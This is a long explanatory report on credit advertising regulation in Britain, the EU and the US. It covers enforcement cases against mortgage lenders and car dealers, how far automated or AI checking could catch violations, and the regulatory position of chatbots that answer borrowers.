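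Among people who saw only the APR and length of each loan, over 80% correctly chose the cheaper loan when it had the lower APR, but only 17% did when it had the higher APR. A loan with a lower APR can cost more in total if it lasts longer. For example, borrowing £1,000 at 15% APR over three years costs about £231 in interest, while borrowing it at 25% over one year costs about £126. Among people who saw only the APR, 61% picked the loan with the lower rate as the cheaper one every time.

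Adding the total amount repayable raised the share of correct answers to between roughly 70% and 90%, a gain of 4 to 53 percentage points depending on the pair. Much of this gain is unsurprising, because participants were looking for the lower total and the display showed them both. The loan with the lower total is also not necessarily the better choice, since the three-year borrower keeps the money longer and has smaller monthly payments. Still, borrowers who want to know what a loan will cost them in pounds evidently need to see that figure. The explanation of how the length of a loan affects its cost had limited and mixed effects.

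The mixed display is the most relevant to general duties because it imitates a market where each lender chooses the measure it thinks clearest. On average, participants did worse with it than with the APR alone. Only 44% found the products easy to compare, against 60% to 80% in the other groups. Customers would struggle to compare products even if each lender had good reasons for its choice. The FCA concluded that letting some firms replace the APR could harm consumers, and that lenders might choose whichever measure makes their product look best.

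This kind of experiment can't show how much people rely on the APR when they borrow real money. In the FCA's 2024 survey, only 12% of people with high-cost credit had considered the interest rate or APR when they took it out, while 21% had considered the size of each repayment and 18% the total payable. But among people who shopped around for a personal loan, 49% chose their lender for its low rate. The APR may therefore matter less to people who use high-cost credit, even though they pay more to borrow.

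The 51% threshold is also under discussion, since up to 49% of successful applicants can be charged more than the advertised rate. In 2022, the consumer website MoneySavingExpert recommended that Britain return to its earlier threshold of 66% and cap how far the actual rate can exceed the advertised one. The FCA noted that a third of borrowers could still miss out on the advertised rate at 66%, and suggested the simpler idea of showing the highest possible APR beside the representative one.

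### The European Union adds detail

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026, the day the FCA published its policy statement. Britain's representative example came from the previous directive, from 2008, so the British and EU lists of required figures remain similar.

Article 7 of the new directive sets a general duty that advertising must be fair, clear and not misleading, and that its wording must not create false expectations about the availability or cost of credit. Article 8 is more detailed and requires all credit advertising to carry a prominent warning, "Caution! Borrowing money costs money", or equivalent wording. If an advertisement gives an interest rate or any figure for the cost of credit, it must also state the borrowing rate and charges, the amount of credit and the APR. Where applicable, it must also state the duration,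 the instalments, the total payable, and the cash price and any advance payment. A shorter list is enough in media that can't display text, such as radio.

Article 8 also deals with what an advertisement suggests. Member states have to ban some claims and may choose to ban others.

| Claims every member state must ban | Claims a member state may ban |
|---|---|
| Credit would improve the consumer's financial situation | Emphasis on how easily or quickly the consumer can get credit |
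| Existing debts, or credit recorded in databases, have little or no influence on an application | A discount that depends on taking the credit |
| False suggestions that credit increases financial resources, replaces savings or raises living standards | Grace periods of more than three months before repayment |

"Decision in minutes" can therefore be lawful in one member state and banned in another. In Britain it probably just requires the shop to show an APR. A lender that advertises in several countries needs a separate set of rules for each, including the wording of each country's warning. A program can look up the required warning and check for the exact wording. It will have more trouble detecting a claim that credit improves someone's finances, because an advertiser can imply this with a photograph of a family on holiday.

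### What a general duty leaves for a program to check

The best argument for Britain's change is that detailed rules can forbid harmless wording. A customer who is paid every Friday might find "£13.83 a week" more useful than a monthly figure, but the old rule banned it however clearly the advertisement explained the payments. Detailed rules also become outdated. The FCA's predecessors wrote these before short videos and chatbots became ordinary ways to sell a loan, while a duty to make customers understand applies to any medium.

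The change may also suit language models. Under the Duty, firms dealing one-to-one with a customer should tailor information where appropriate and ask whether the customer has understood it. A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can do both, at least in form. A model that adapts its explanation to a confused borrower may meet the Duty better than one that recites a representative example.

The FCA argues that the Duty already catches the conduct behind the deleted rules and that lenders gain flexibility, two claims that are in some tension. Both hold only where an old rule banned wording that misled nobody, as with a well-explained weekly figure. The change is worthwhile if there are many such cases, but with only a few, lenders have swapped a clear test for a vaguer one and gained little. The FCA didn't quantify the benefits. It estimated that reading and analysing the changes would cost 25,612 firms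 a total of £7.33 million, and acknowledged that some might at first find compliance harder to interpret and demonstrate. About 98% of the 25,612 firms are small, and few are likely to have much legal staff.

Legal experts have similar doubts about the FCA's plan to rewrite its mortgage rules around the Duty. In Law360's *FCA's Mortgage Rules Revamp Could Boost Misselling Risk*, they warn that the plan could lead home buyers into poor decisions. Mortgages involve larger sums and closer advice than buying a sofa on credit, so the warning only partly applies to such purchases.

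The old rule on "interest free" is the clearest example of what automated checking lost. Suppose a shop sells a £1,000 sofa for twelve payments of £85, which include a £20 arrangement fee but no interest. The customer pays £1,020, more than the cash price, so advertising the deal as "interest free" would have broken the old rule. Fixed code could catch this by comparing the two numbers. Under the general duties, the answer depends on whether the advertisement misleads. It almost certainly does if the shop hides the fee. If the advertisement says "interest free, £20 fee" in large type, a developer would have no agreed answer to test a checker against.

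The old rules also required some judgement, since they covered "any similar expression", but they gave a program a definite starting point. A lender can keep using it, because the FCA confirmed that practices which complied with the old rules would still comply under its proposals. A lender that prefers certainty can leave its code as it is, accept that it will reject some harmless advertisements, and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It gives up some of the new freedom by doing so, but for a small firm that may well be worthwhile.

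The Duty's requirement to test communications is harder to automate. A lender can show one advertisement to a few hundred customers and ask what they think the loan costs, but it can't do that for 150,000 personalised messages, each worded differently, or for a chatbot reply that only one borrower will see. It could test a sample, or restrict the model to wording that customers have already understood in tests. The second option is safer, but it brings back much of the fixed wording that the FCA wanted to let lenders drop.

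## How human-written credit offers have broken the rules: the enforcement record

The best-documented violations of US credit advertising law date from before lenders commonly used language models. Two groups of cases describe the advertisements in enough detail to judge whether a program that read only the text would have caught the violation. The CFPB brought one group in 2020 against lenders that mailed mortgage offers to veterans, and the FTC brought the other in the mid-2010s against car dealers.

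### Mortgage mailers sent to veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees mortgages that private lenders make to veterans. After the VA raised concerns about lenders' advertising of these loans, the CFPB investigated their mailers and issued nine consent orders, which are binding settlements. The penalties totaled more than $4.4 million, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Settles with Ninth Mortgage Company*, and Low VA Rates, the last company to settle, paid $1.8 million of that. National Mortgage News' *CFPB fines ninth lender for misleading VA marketing practices* notes that all nine companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

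Two of the orders, the CFPB's *In the Matter of Go Direct Lenders, Inc* (2020) and *In the Matter of ClearPath Lending, Inc* (2020), describe the advertisements one mailing at a time. Go Direct sent more than 700,000 advertisements in about two years, and ClearPath sent millions. Most of the provisions they broke are in section 1026.24 of Regulation Z. The CFPB also applied the Mortgage Acts and Practices Advertising Rule (MAP Rule), which bans misrepresentations about mortgage terms.

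| Mailing | What it stated | What was wrong | Requirement it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go Direct, November 2017, about 30,000 people | "No Application or Processing Fee" | Virtually everyone who took a VA loan in the next three months paid a processing fee | Advertise only terms on offer; MAP Rule on fees |
| Go Direct, May 2018, about 34,000 | "15-year term in an amount up to $453,100" | No repayment terms | Disclosures after a triggering term |
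| Go Direct, June 2018, about 30,000 | 2.75% interest, 2.885% APR | The APR was at least 3.162% | Advertise only terms on offer; MAP Rule on rates |
| Go Direct, February 2019, about 30,000 | "Fixed" in bold capitals; 3.055% APR | The rate varied after three years, and the APR was at least 4.26% | Conditions on the word "fixed"; an accurate APR where rates change |
| ClearPath, July 2017, about 80,600 | "NO Lender Fees"; a payment for the first three years | The rate required two discount points, and later payments were missing | Advertise only terms on offer; disclosures after a triggering term |
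| ClearPath, late 2017, about 260,000 | 2.25% interest in bold; 3.17% APR in smaller type | The APR was at least 3.516% | Interest rate no more conspicuous than the APR; advertise only terms on offer |

Discount points are upfront fees that a borrower pays to get a lower rate. Leaving them out of the calculation understates the APR. Go Direct's June 2018 APR was too low by 0.277 percentage points, more than twice the permitted margin of 0.125. ClearPath also used an out-of-date index.

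Some of the claims were invented. Go Direct sent more than 460,000 mailers telling homeowners that its "records" showed their property had gained 21%, 22% or 23% in value since the previous year. It had no such records. The figure depended on which of three templates the company used, regardless of where the house was. The CFPB found that these mailers were likely to mislead people and affect their decisions about a loan.

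Sovereign Lending Group told 87,000 people to "Take $27,909 CASH-OUT FOR ONLY $113.94 PER MONTH!" In a cash-out refinance, a new and larger mortgage replaces the old one and the borrower keeps the difference. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, explains that Sovereign had calculated the payment on the cash alone, without the existing mortgage. $113.94 is exactly the monthly payment on $27,909 over 30 years at 2.75%, but a borrower who still owed $200,000 on the old mortgage would pay about $930 a month at that rate. Sovereign paid $460,000 in a settlement. Prime Choice Funding settled on the same day and paid $645,000, partly for an understated APR in a mailer to 84,000 people.

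Several lenders also posed as the government. Go Direct printed the year on its envelopes the way the Internal Revenue Service does and headed the contents "VA Policy Change Advisory". ClearPath gave each recipient a "VA Loan ID Number". Sovereign used light green paper like that of the VA's certificates. The law firm Goodwin (2020) describes another lender that promised 26,000 people "No Out of Pocket Expenses", though some of its products did carry them. Low VA Rates, among other faults, made misleading comparisons between loans, asked misleading rhetorical questions and suggested that its mortgages could eliminate debt.

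The orders' main safeguard against repeat violations was a human reviewer. Low VA Rates, for example, had to appoint an official to check every mortgage advertisement before use. The Go Direct and ClearPath orders also define "clearly and prominently" for those two companies, in terms that a program could largely test. A disclosure must be in at least 10-point type, contrast with its background and appear on the same side of the page as the term that triggers it. The CFPB set this measurable standard after the companies had failed to meet a loose one, whereas Britain has recently moved from measurable standards to looser ones.

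The penalties were small for the volume of mail. Go Direct paid $150,000, or about 21 cents for each advertisement.

### Car dealers and the fine print

In 2012 Billion Auto, a chain of 20 dealerships in Iowa, Montana and South Dakota, accepted an FTC order not to misrepresent the cost of buying or leasing a car. By December 2014 it had agreed to pay $360,000 for breaking that order, according to the FTC. The settlement also covered Nichols Media, the family-controlled company that handled the chain's advertising. *Court Enters $360,000 Consent Judgment Against Auto Dealership And Advertising Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, confirms that the court's judgment applied to both companies. The 2012 order had extended to any company in active participation with the dealer, so it still applied when a separate firm wrote the ads.

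Many of these advertisements were for leases, which have their own disclosure law, but the dealers used the same methods to sell loans. The FTC describes a Billion television spot that offered a car at "$179 MO." and showed the conditions in tiny type for three seconds. Only repeat customers who were also veterans or members of the military could get that price, and they had to pay $2,000 plus the first month's payment upfront. In a radio advertisement, an announcer read an offer of a Nissan Altima for $99 a month at normal speed, then rushed through the other terms in the last few seconds. It was a three-year lease with $5,000 down, which is more than the $3,564 total of the 36 advertised payments.

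The FTC sued Ramey Motors, a group in Virginia and West Virginia, at the same time and on similar grounds. One of its advertisements offered a Toyota pickup for $389 a month. The small print gave a $2,000 downpayment, a term of 75 months and an APR of 3.99%, which are the main terms an advertiser must disclose when it states a payment amount. The FTC objected that viewers could not reasonably be expected to notice the downpayment. In another Ramey advertisement, credit terms filling eleven lines appeared for two seconds.

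New World Auto, which traded with two other Dallas dealers as Southwest Kia, paid $85,000 in 2016 for breaking an order from 2014. It mailed an offer of a new car for $179 a month. The mailer disclosed, in print that the FTC said was too small to read without magnification, that the buyer owed $1,999 at the start and $8,271 at the end of the 38-month term. The final payment was larger than the 38 monthly payments combined, which came to $6,802. A television advertisement aimed at people with repossessions or foreclosures offered cars for $250 a month. The small print showed that this payment assumed an APR of 4.25%, which few if any of those viewers could get.

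Trophy Nissan, also near Dallas, advertised "$1 gets you out of your current loan or lease!" but added whatever the customer still owed beyond the car's value to the new loan. The television version had a disclaimer, partly in a colour close to the background, but the FTC found that the versions on Facebook and Twitter stated no conditions. Trophy also promised to match customers' tax refunds and mentioned a $1,000 limit only in tiny type. A Spanish-language newspaper advertisement gave a $100 lease payment in large print and the $3,264 due at the start in small English print. The FTC's complaint also covered advertisements that used triggering terms without clear disclosures.

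In a wider sweep in 2015, the FTC made that last allegation against all three dealers whose advertising it challenged. One of them, Ross Nissan, had advertised "$0 down*, 0% APR financing*, 0 payments*, and 0 problems", but customers could get the featured monthly payment only by making a downpayment and accepting an APR well above zero.

### What a check of the text would have caught

These violations fall into four types, and a checker that sees only the words would do well on one of them.

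| Type of violation | Example | Would the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms not on offer | Go Direct's "No Application or Processing Fee" | Usually not. The checker needs the lender's fees, rates and loan records |
| Triggering term without its disclosures | Go Direct's "15-year term" | Yes, almost always |
| Disclosures present but obscured | Ramey's pickup at $389 a month | No. The checker needs the layout, the timing or the sound |
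| False overall impression | Trophy's "$1" offer | Sometimes, if the checker knows how the product works |

Missing disclosures are the most promising violations to check for automatically. ClearPath's payment for the first three years is slightly harder to check than Go Direct's "15-year term", because a checker has to notice that a 30-year loan has another 27 years of payments to account for. Fixed code could make this check if someone entered the terms in a standard form, and a language model could probably do it from the mailer itself.

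False terms are much harder to detect. No reader of "No Application or Processing Fee" could have known that nearly every customer paid one, and the 2.885% APR looked plausible beside 2.75% interest. A check of the text finds such claims only when the advertisement contradicts itself, as the June 2018 mailer did. Its front page offered its terms to people with credit scores "as low as 500", but the fine print restricted them to scores of 740 or higher. The claim about house prices could not be detected from a single letter, but anyone who compared letters sent to several cities would have become suspicious, because every house had supposedly gained exactly the same percentage. A lender that checks messages one at a time will miss this kind of fault, no matter how good the checker is.

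When a dealer hides a disclosure, a transcript can make the advertisement look better than it was. Ramey's small print would pass a program that checks for a downpayment, a term and an APR. The transcript omits how the disclosure was displayed, but this is often easy to measure. A program given the type size, or the number of words on screen and how long they appear, could reject most of the dealers' advertisements without analyzing what they say. It would need a threshold, which Regulation Z does not set for car loans. The FTC's test in the 2015 cases was whether consumers would actually notice, read and understand the disclosure, which depends only partly on type size.

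A language model might improve most on fixed code in detecting false impressions. A word search finds nothing wrong with "$1 gets you out of your current loan", but a language model should be able to use general information about car finance to flag it, since a dealer will not pay off a customer's debt for a dollar. The model should also flag Sovereign's $113.94 a month, because that figure leaves out the mortgage being refinanced. A program that only recalculated the payment would have approved it. When a mailing imitates a government notice, a model that reads only the text could detect a phrase such as ClearPath's "VA Loan ID Number", but not the green paper Sovereign used.

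The Go Direct order gives nine examples of faults, if the credit score contradiction is counted separately from the false APR in the same mailer. Three are visible in the wording alone (the contradiction, the misuse of "fixed" and the missing repayment terms). Four depend on outside facts (the two false APRs, the processing fee and the house prices). The other two take judgement or knowledge of VA loans to catch. They are the government look-alike and a claim of "No Appraisal, No Assets, & No Income Documentation Needed", which was generally true of one VA product in the mailers and false of another. A system that read text perfectly would therefore have caught three to five of the nine. The CFPB chose these examples to illustrate its case, and the proportion among all violations could be quite different, but they still give reason to doubt that better reading is enough.

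### Mistakes that nobody intended

Credit advertising violations include ordinary mistakes as well as the sales tactics prominent in the CFPB and FTC cases. Bank examiners, who visit institutions whether or not anyone has complained, find such mistakes. According to Burns, Federal Reserve examination data show that banks continue to struggle with the advertising rules.

In the case of the home equity line whose borrowers never received the advertised discount, the bank's marketing staff had accurately described the product the bank meant to sell. The failure was in loan administration, and Burns attributes it to staff turnover, human error and a misreading of the bank's procedures for the discount. It was still a violation, because the rule requires advertised terms to be available, whatever the bank intended. A language model that wrote the same advertisement from the same product description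 would have broken the same rule. A bank can catch this kind of failure by comparing a sample of new accounts with the advertisement.

Burns also found that examiners often identify violations on websites, and that these can arise when a bank hires an outside designer who doesn't know the advertising rules. A general-purpose language model is in some ways like that designer. It may well have more information about Regulation Z than a web designer does, but it won't have a particular bank's fees unless someone supplies them. Burns notes that smaller banks may rely on a few knowledgeable, long-serving employees, and recommends written policies and checklists because those employees eventually leave. The same documents would be useful as instructions for a model.

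### Why the cases give no error rate

The enforcement record doesn't show how often people get credit offers wrong, which we would want to know to compare them with language models. It lists offers that regulators investigated and found unlawful, but not how many lawful offers lenders sent in the same period. The selection was also far from random. The CFPB looked at VA mortgages because the VA had complained about them, and the FTC penalized Billion and New World, dealers that were already under orders.

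The count also depends on what counts as a single violation. ClearPath's July 2017 mailer made a false claim about fees, left out the later payments and the later interest rate, gave an APR based on a stale index and implied that a cash-out loan required no equity in the home. That could be one faulty advertisement, five faults or 80,600 unlawful letters. The choice matters when comparing people with AI because human-written campaigns repeat a few templates. Go Direct's staff wrote one bad sentence about house prices, and the company mailed it hundreds of thousands of times. One careful reader could have stopped it. A model that writes each message from scratch might make fewer errors per message but still leave reviewers far more distinct errors to find.

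Raw counts can be a misleading measure of how much advertising breaks the rules, as British figures show. The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* reports that authorised firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions that year after the regulator intervened, compared with under 600 in 2021. The FCA partly attributes this more than thirtyfold increase to new technology that helps it find non-compliant firms earlier and in larger numbers. The financial news site FIN adds that one firm accounted for 6,792 of the 2024 withdrawals, and that many of these were old promotions it removed as a precaution.

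Most of the British interventions that can be traced to a sector also did not involve lenders. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation on behalf of customers, accounted for 9,197 of the 2024 total. In a passage quoted in the FCA's *Information on financial promotions* (2025), the regulator named credit brokers among the most common sources of breaches, but the headline total includes no separate figure for them. Actuarial Post's *FCA cracks down on misleading car finance claims adverts* reports another 170 advertisements changed or removed in one month, for a total of 1,200 since January 2024. In these advertisements, claims companies were offering to win back money on car loans.

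### Enforcement since 2025

Federal enforcement in the United States has fallen so far that a lack of recent cases does not show that advertising has improved. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, report figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Since the Trump administration took control, the CFPB has closed 83% of its examinations and dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its enforcement cases because it said they did not fit its new priorities. It used to launch about 29 enforcement actions a year, but between April 2025 and October 2026 it launched only one, against Synapse Financial Technologies, which was not about credit advertising.

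Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026) describes a Guardian analysis that reached a similar conclusion about consumer protection lawsuits and found that complaints were rising at the same time. Both outlets are hostile to the administration, but the auditor's figures carry weight regardless of the commentary around them. Salon's *The Trump administration’s plan for protecting consumers?* (2026) reports that the CFPB's acting head, Russell Vought, boasted to Congress in July about the change in approach.

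The agency has also withdrawn guidance, including a 2020 advisory on special credit programs for underserved communities, which it called outdated, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. That advisory dealt with access to credit, and the advertising provisions of Regulation Z and their commentary still apply. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB has decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints. Without those accounts, outsiders will find it harder to see whether lenders follow the advertising provisions.

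The FTC has continued to pursue car dealers, sometimes together with a state. The agency and the Maryland attorney general settled with Lindsay Automotive Group over advertised prices that left out mandatory fees, and the company agreed to pay Maryland a $3.1 million penalty and to compensate customers, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Auto Dealer Group Agrees to Pay More Than $3M*.

The largest recent settlements came from the states. In September 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general announced a settlement with Credit Acceptance, a large car finance company, worth $694 million in cash and debt relief and subject to court approval. The allegations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Joins Nationwide Bipartisan Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) include making loans that the company knew were likely to default, which is more serious than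 omitting an APR but a different kind of wrong. Snap Financial's agreement to pay 17 Republican-led states $664 million is closer to advertising law because the claims concerned misleading disclosures about its leases (Law360's *Snap Financial Reaches $664M Settlement With Red States* details who was paid). That sum is about 150 times the total penalties from the veterans' mortgage sweep, so a lender that ignores disclosure rules because the CFPB is less active is taking a considerable risk.

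As of December 2026, no enforcement action over an AI-written credit offer is known in the United States or Britain. This is weak evidence that such offers comply. The Go Direct and ClearPath orders describe what each mailer contained and hold the company responsible, but they don't record who drafted the words. A similar order today might not mention a language model even if one had written the whole mailer. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* also reports that the CFPB has committed to avoiding "novel legal theories". A case that treated a chatbot's reply as an advertisement would probably need a new theory, though a case over a false APR in an AI-written mailer would not.

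Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is ready to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. The warnings cover AI in general, so a lender's chatbot or marketing tool would be only one possible target.

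## What is known about AI systems already speaking to borrowers

A British borrower can ask a lender's chatbot about loans, or a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The FCA's rules cover the lender's chatbot, but the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit. Much of the evidence it gathered in 2026 is about these general-purpose chatbots. Most of that evidence concerns how people use chatbots and what protection they think they have, and it does not measure whether the replies follow credit rules.

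### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions, a consumer survey, focus groups and meetings with firms, academics and consumer groups. These sources can show what firms plan and what customers expect, but not how often a chatbot misstates a rate.

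Mills sorts uses of AI by the role left to the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. At the consultant stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the human decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors an AI that acts within agreed limits. Someone who asks a chatbot which of three loans to take and then applies for one is at the consultant stage.

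In Mills's assessment, the Consumer Duty still works at that stage and comes under real pressure only when AI acts continuously for the customer. The regulatory perimeter, which defines the activities that need FCA authorisation, comes under pressure sooner, because a personalised recommendation can resemble a regulated activity and still fall outside the perimeter. So a chatbot that recommends loans is enough to create the gap for borrowers, even without autonomous agents.

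The assessment of the Duty may be too generous for credit offers, because it is hard to test whether customers understand a chatbot's replies. Mills accepts that personalised conversations may make understanding harder to prove.

The review makes seven recommendations. The first is that the FCA study how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt management, and finish within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. The FCA would examine how the rules on advice and financial promotions apply to conversations with these models. After the study, it would amend its guidance, ask the government to change which activities the FCA regulates, or change nothing. The other recommendations cover coordination between regulators, monitoring of autonomous systems, a larger FCA testing programme, foundations for AI agents, AI tools for supervisors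 and a public-interest service that helps people with their finances.

The study's list of subjects does not include credit cards or personal loans. Mills's examples of promotion rules that may be relevant come from the investment and mortgage rulebooks, not from CONC 3, the chapter on credit advertising. The lists are not exhaustive, so the study could still include CONC 3, but credit advertising was evidently not the main concern.

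### What the regulator did next

In its first response in July, the FCA praised the review and called its own reliance on broad principles critical to keeping pace with AI. A week after publication, the government accepted a separate proposal that it and the FCA review whether to change the regulatory perimeter for AI-generated financial guidance, according to MLex's *UK govt accepts call for regulators to clarify AI rules* (2026). Executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group had developed the proposal. Banks have an interest in the outcome because they must follow rules that AI systems offering competing guidance do not.

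The FCA gave its fuller response on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Rusu (2026). The FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu asked providers of general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, but set no deadline. She also said that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, though a chatbot that gave forty borrowers the wrong APR might well not count as a major incident.

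On the same day, the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice. They introduce no new requirements, but they include some of the few official observations of systems that regulated firms actually use. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Rusu criticised tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or had overstated capabilities. A tool could avoid all of these serious faults and still quote a monthly payment without the representative example.

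Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate changing the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). In late November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI agents, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA therefore hopes to influence companies it does not regulate mainly through requests.

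A disclaimer could correct a borrower's belief that the FCA endorses an answer, but it would not correct a wrong figure. Adding an explanation also had little consistent effect in the FCA's experiment on APRs.

### Why a general-purpose chatbot falls outside the rules

British law regulates activities carried on by way of business, whatever technology a firm uses. In the FCA's view, a general-purpose chatbot is not regulated, because it responds to all sorts of prompts and is not set up to help consumers with financial decisions. A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably is regulated. Because the test is the product's purpose, the same statement about a loan can be regulated in one product and unregulated in another.

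The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position that users of these systems are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he points out that the FCA itself acknowledges that people use the systems to make financial decisions and warns that the answers may be misleading. If the legal test is the activity, a general label on the product seems a weak reason to ignore what it does when someone asks for a recommendation.

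The FCA's position is easier to defend for a chatbot whose developer earns nothing from the borrower's choice, because answering questions about everything, including loans, is not obviously a business of advising on loans. The argument weakens once the developer's income depends on the answer. Mills expects referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing to develop, and warns that activity much like regulated activity could become established before oversight adapts. A developer that took a fee for each borrower it sent to a lender would look a lot like a credit broker, and credit brokers need authorisation.

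### What users believe about their protection

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* provides the most quoted figure on this subject: 44% of respondents "mistakenly believe AI-generated financial information is regulated". The regulator surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 through Attest, an online survey platform. All owned investments or would consider buying some in the next twelve months. Had the sample been random, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way.

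The FCA's summary does not give the wording of the question, which matters because some AI-generated financial information is regulated, such as a reply from a bank's own chatbot. A respondent thinking of such a reply would have been right. The survey's other result on protection is clearer evidence of misunderstanding, because 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong.

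Among respondents, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, but 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. A person can hold all these beliefs, since someone who expects compensation for a bad answer has less reason to check it.

An earlier and larger FCA survey had a similar result. In April 2026, 5,026 consumers of retail financial services considered a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool gave advice about investment options. Only 40% correctly identified that there was no formal route to recourse, EconoTimes reports.

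Both questions concerned investing. People who borrow at high cost are often short of money and time, which could make them check less or make them more suspicious of an offer. The surveys don't show which. There are signs that trust in AI matters for debt too. Mills found that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, and that demand for AI to make decisions was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments. DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of generative AI*, which the FCA and Britain's competition regulator commissioned, also covered debt, but it too studied the tools' users rather than the accuracy of the replies.

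### Tests, complaints and a ruling

In a test published in November 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools and had experts score the replies. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the mistake. Which? has also warned the Mills Review about AI tools that produce poor or misleading information.

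That error matters here because borrowers' questions often contain false assumptions, such as that an interest rate and an APR are the same, and an answer that accepts the assumption will mislead them. But the models are a year old, and the questions ranged from travel to legal rights. The scores measured general quality, so an answer could have scored well without any of the disclosures that a credit advertisement requires.

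To test credit offers, researchers would instead need to ask each lender's chatbot the same questions many times, in varied wording, and compare the replies with both the rules and the lender's actual terms. Without checking the lender's terms, they would miss false figures like those that made up much of the CFPB's case against the veterans' mortgage lenders.

The CFPB's 2023 report on chatbots described complaints from bank customers who could not get a clear answer or reach a person. Most of those chatbots were older and simpler than today's AI systems, and the complaints were more about poor service than misstated terms.

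The best-known ruling on a chatbot's misstatement, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns an airline. A man asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but a page linked from the same reply stated that he could not. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

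A similar dispute could easily arise over a loan if a chatbot promised one fee and the contract stated another. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and it applied ordinary negligence law. It therefore helps a customer who relied on a false statement and lost money, but does little about a reply that was true but lacked a required disclosure.

### Who answers for the statement

The answer depends on who runs the system and whose credit it promotes.

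| Source of the statement | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's own chatbot | The lender, even if another company supplied the model | The lender, under the ban on deception, and under Regulation Z if the reply is an advertisement |
| Dealer or marketing agency promoting the loan | The firm that makes the promotion, and often the lender too | Anyone who advertises the credit, so possibly both |
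| General-purpose chatbot with no tie to a lender | Outside the FCA's remit; general consumer law may apply | Possibly the developer, under the ban on deception |
| Advertisement beside or inside an AI answer | The lender; the platform's position is less clear | The lender; the platform has some protection as a medium |

Responsibility is simplest to assign when the chatbot is the lender's own. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply, and Mills notes that a firm using AI to promote products faces the same tests as any other firm. A lender could try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, but its duty to the borrower would stay the same. Advertising agencies can also be liable, as in the case of the company that ran Billion Auto's advertising.

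A developer that only supplies the model is further from the borrower. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, alleging that it gave users the means to produce false customer reviews. The agency set aside the order in that case in December 2025, so a developer currently has little to fear from the FTC if a lender misuses its tool. The developer is in a weaker position when its own chatbot answers the borrower, because the borrower then relies on a statement that comes directly from the developer.

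Mills suggests that consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress in cases involving a general-purpose chatbot in Britain. He also cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. In a 2025 paper, it found that such law is neutral about technology but that its effect depends on context.

Advertising inside AI answers raises a harder problem. The Truth in Lending Act exempts the owner of a medium, as such, from liability for the credit advertisements it carries. That protects a newspaper that prints a dealer's advertisement, and it would probably protect a platform that shows a lender's finished text beside a reply. But the platform's model might rewrite the offer to suit the conversation. If the lender supplied "$333.97 a month for 48 months, 16.7% APR", the borrower might read "you could pay about $334 a month with this lender", which keeps the triggering term and drops the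 disclosures. The platform is then arguably an author, and it is doubtful that the exemption still applies. The lender may also be liable for an offer it never saw. It can reduce that risk by requiring by contract that the platform show the lender's wording unchanged.

### Using the law of deception

Because so much of this is unsettled, the general US ban on unfair or deceptive practices is an attractive tool. A statement is deceptive, whether or not anyone intended to deceive, if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. If a store's chatbot describes a deferred-interest card as "six months interest-free", a reasonable customer would conclude that no interest will be due for those months whatever happens, and the claim would influence the decision to buy. The store cannot defend itself by showing that nobody wrote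 the sentence or that its instructions to the model were correct.

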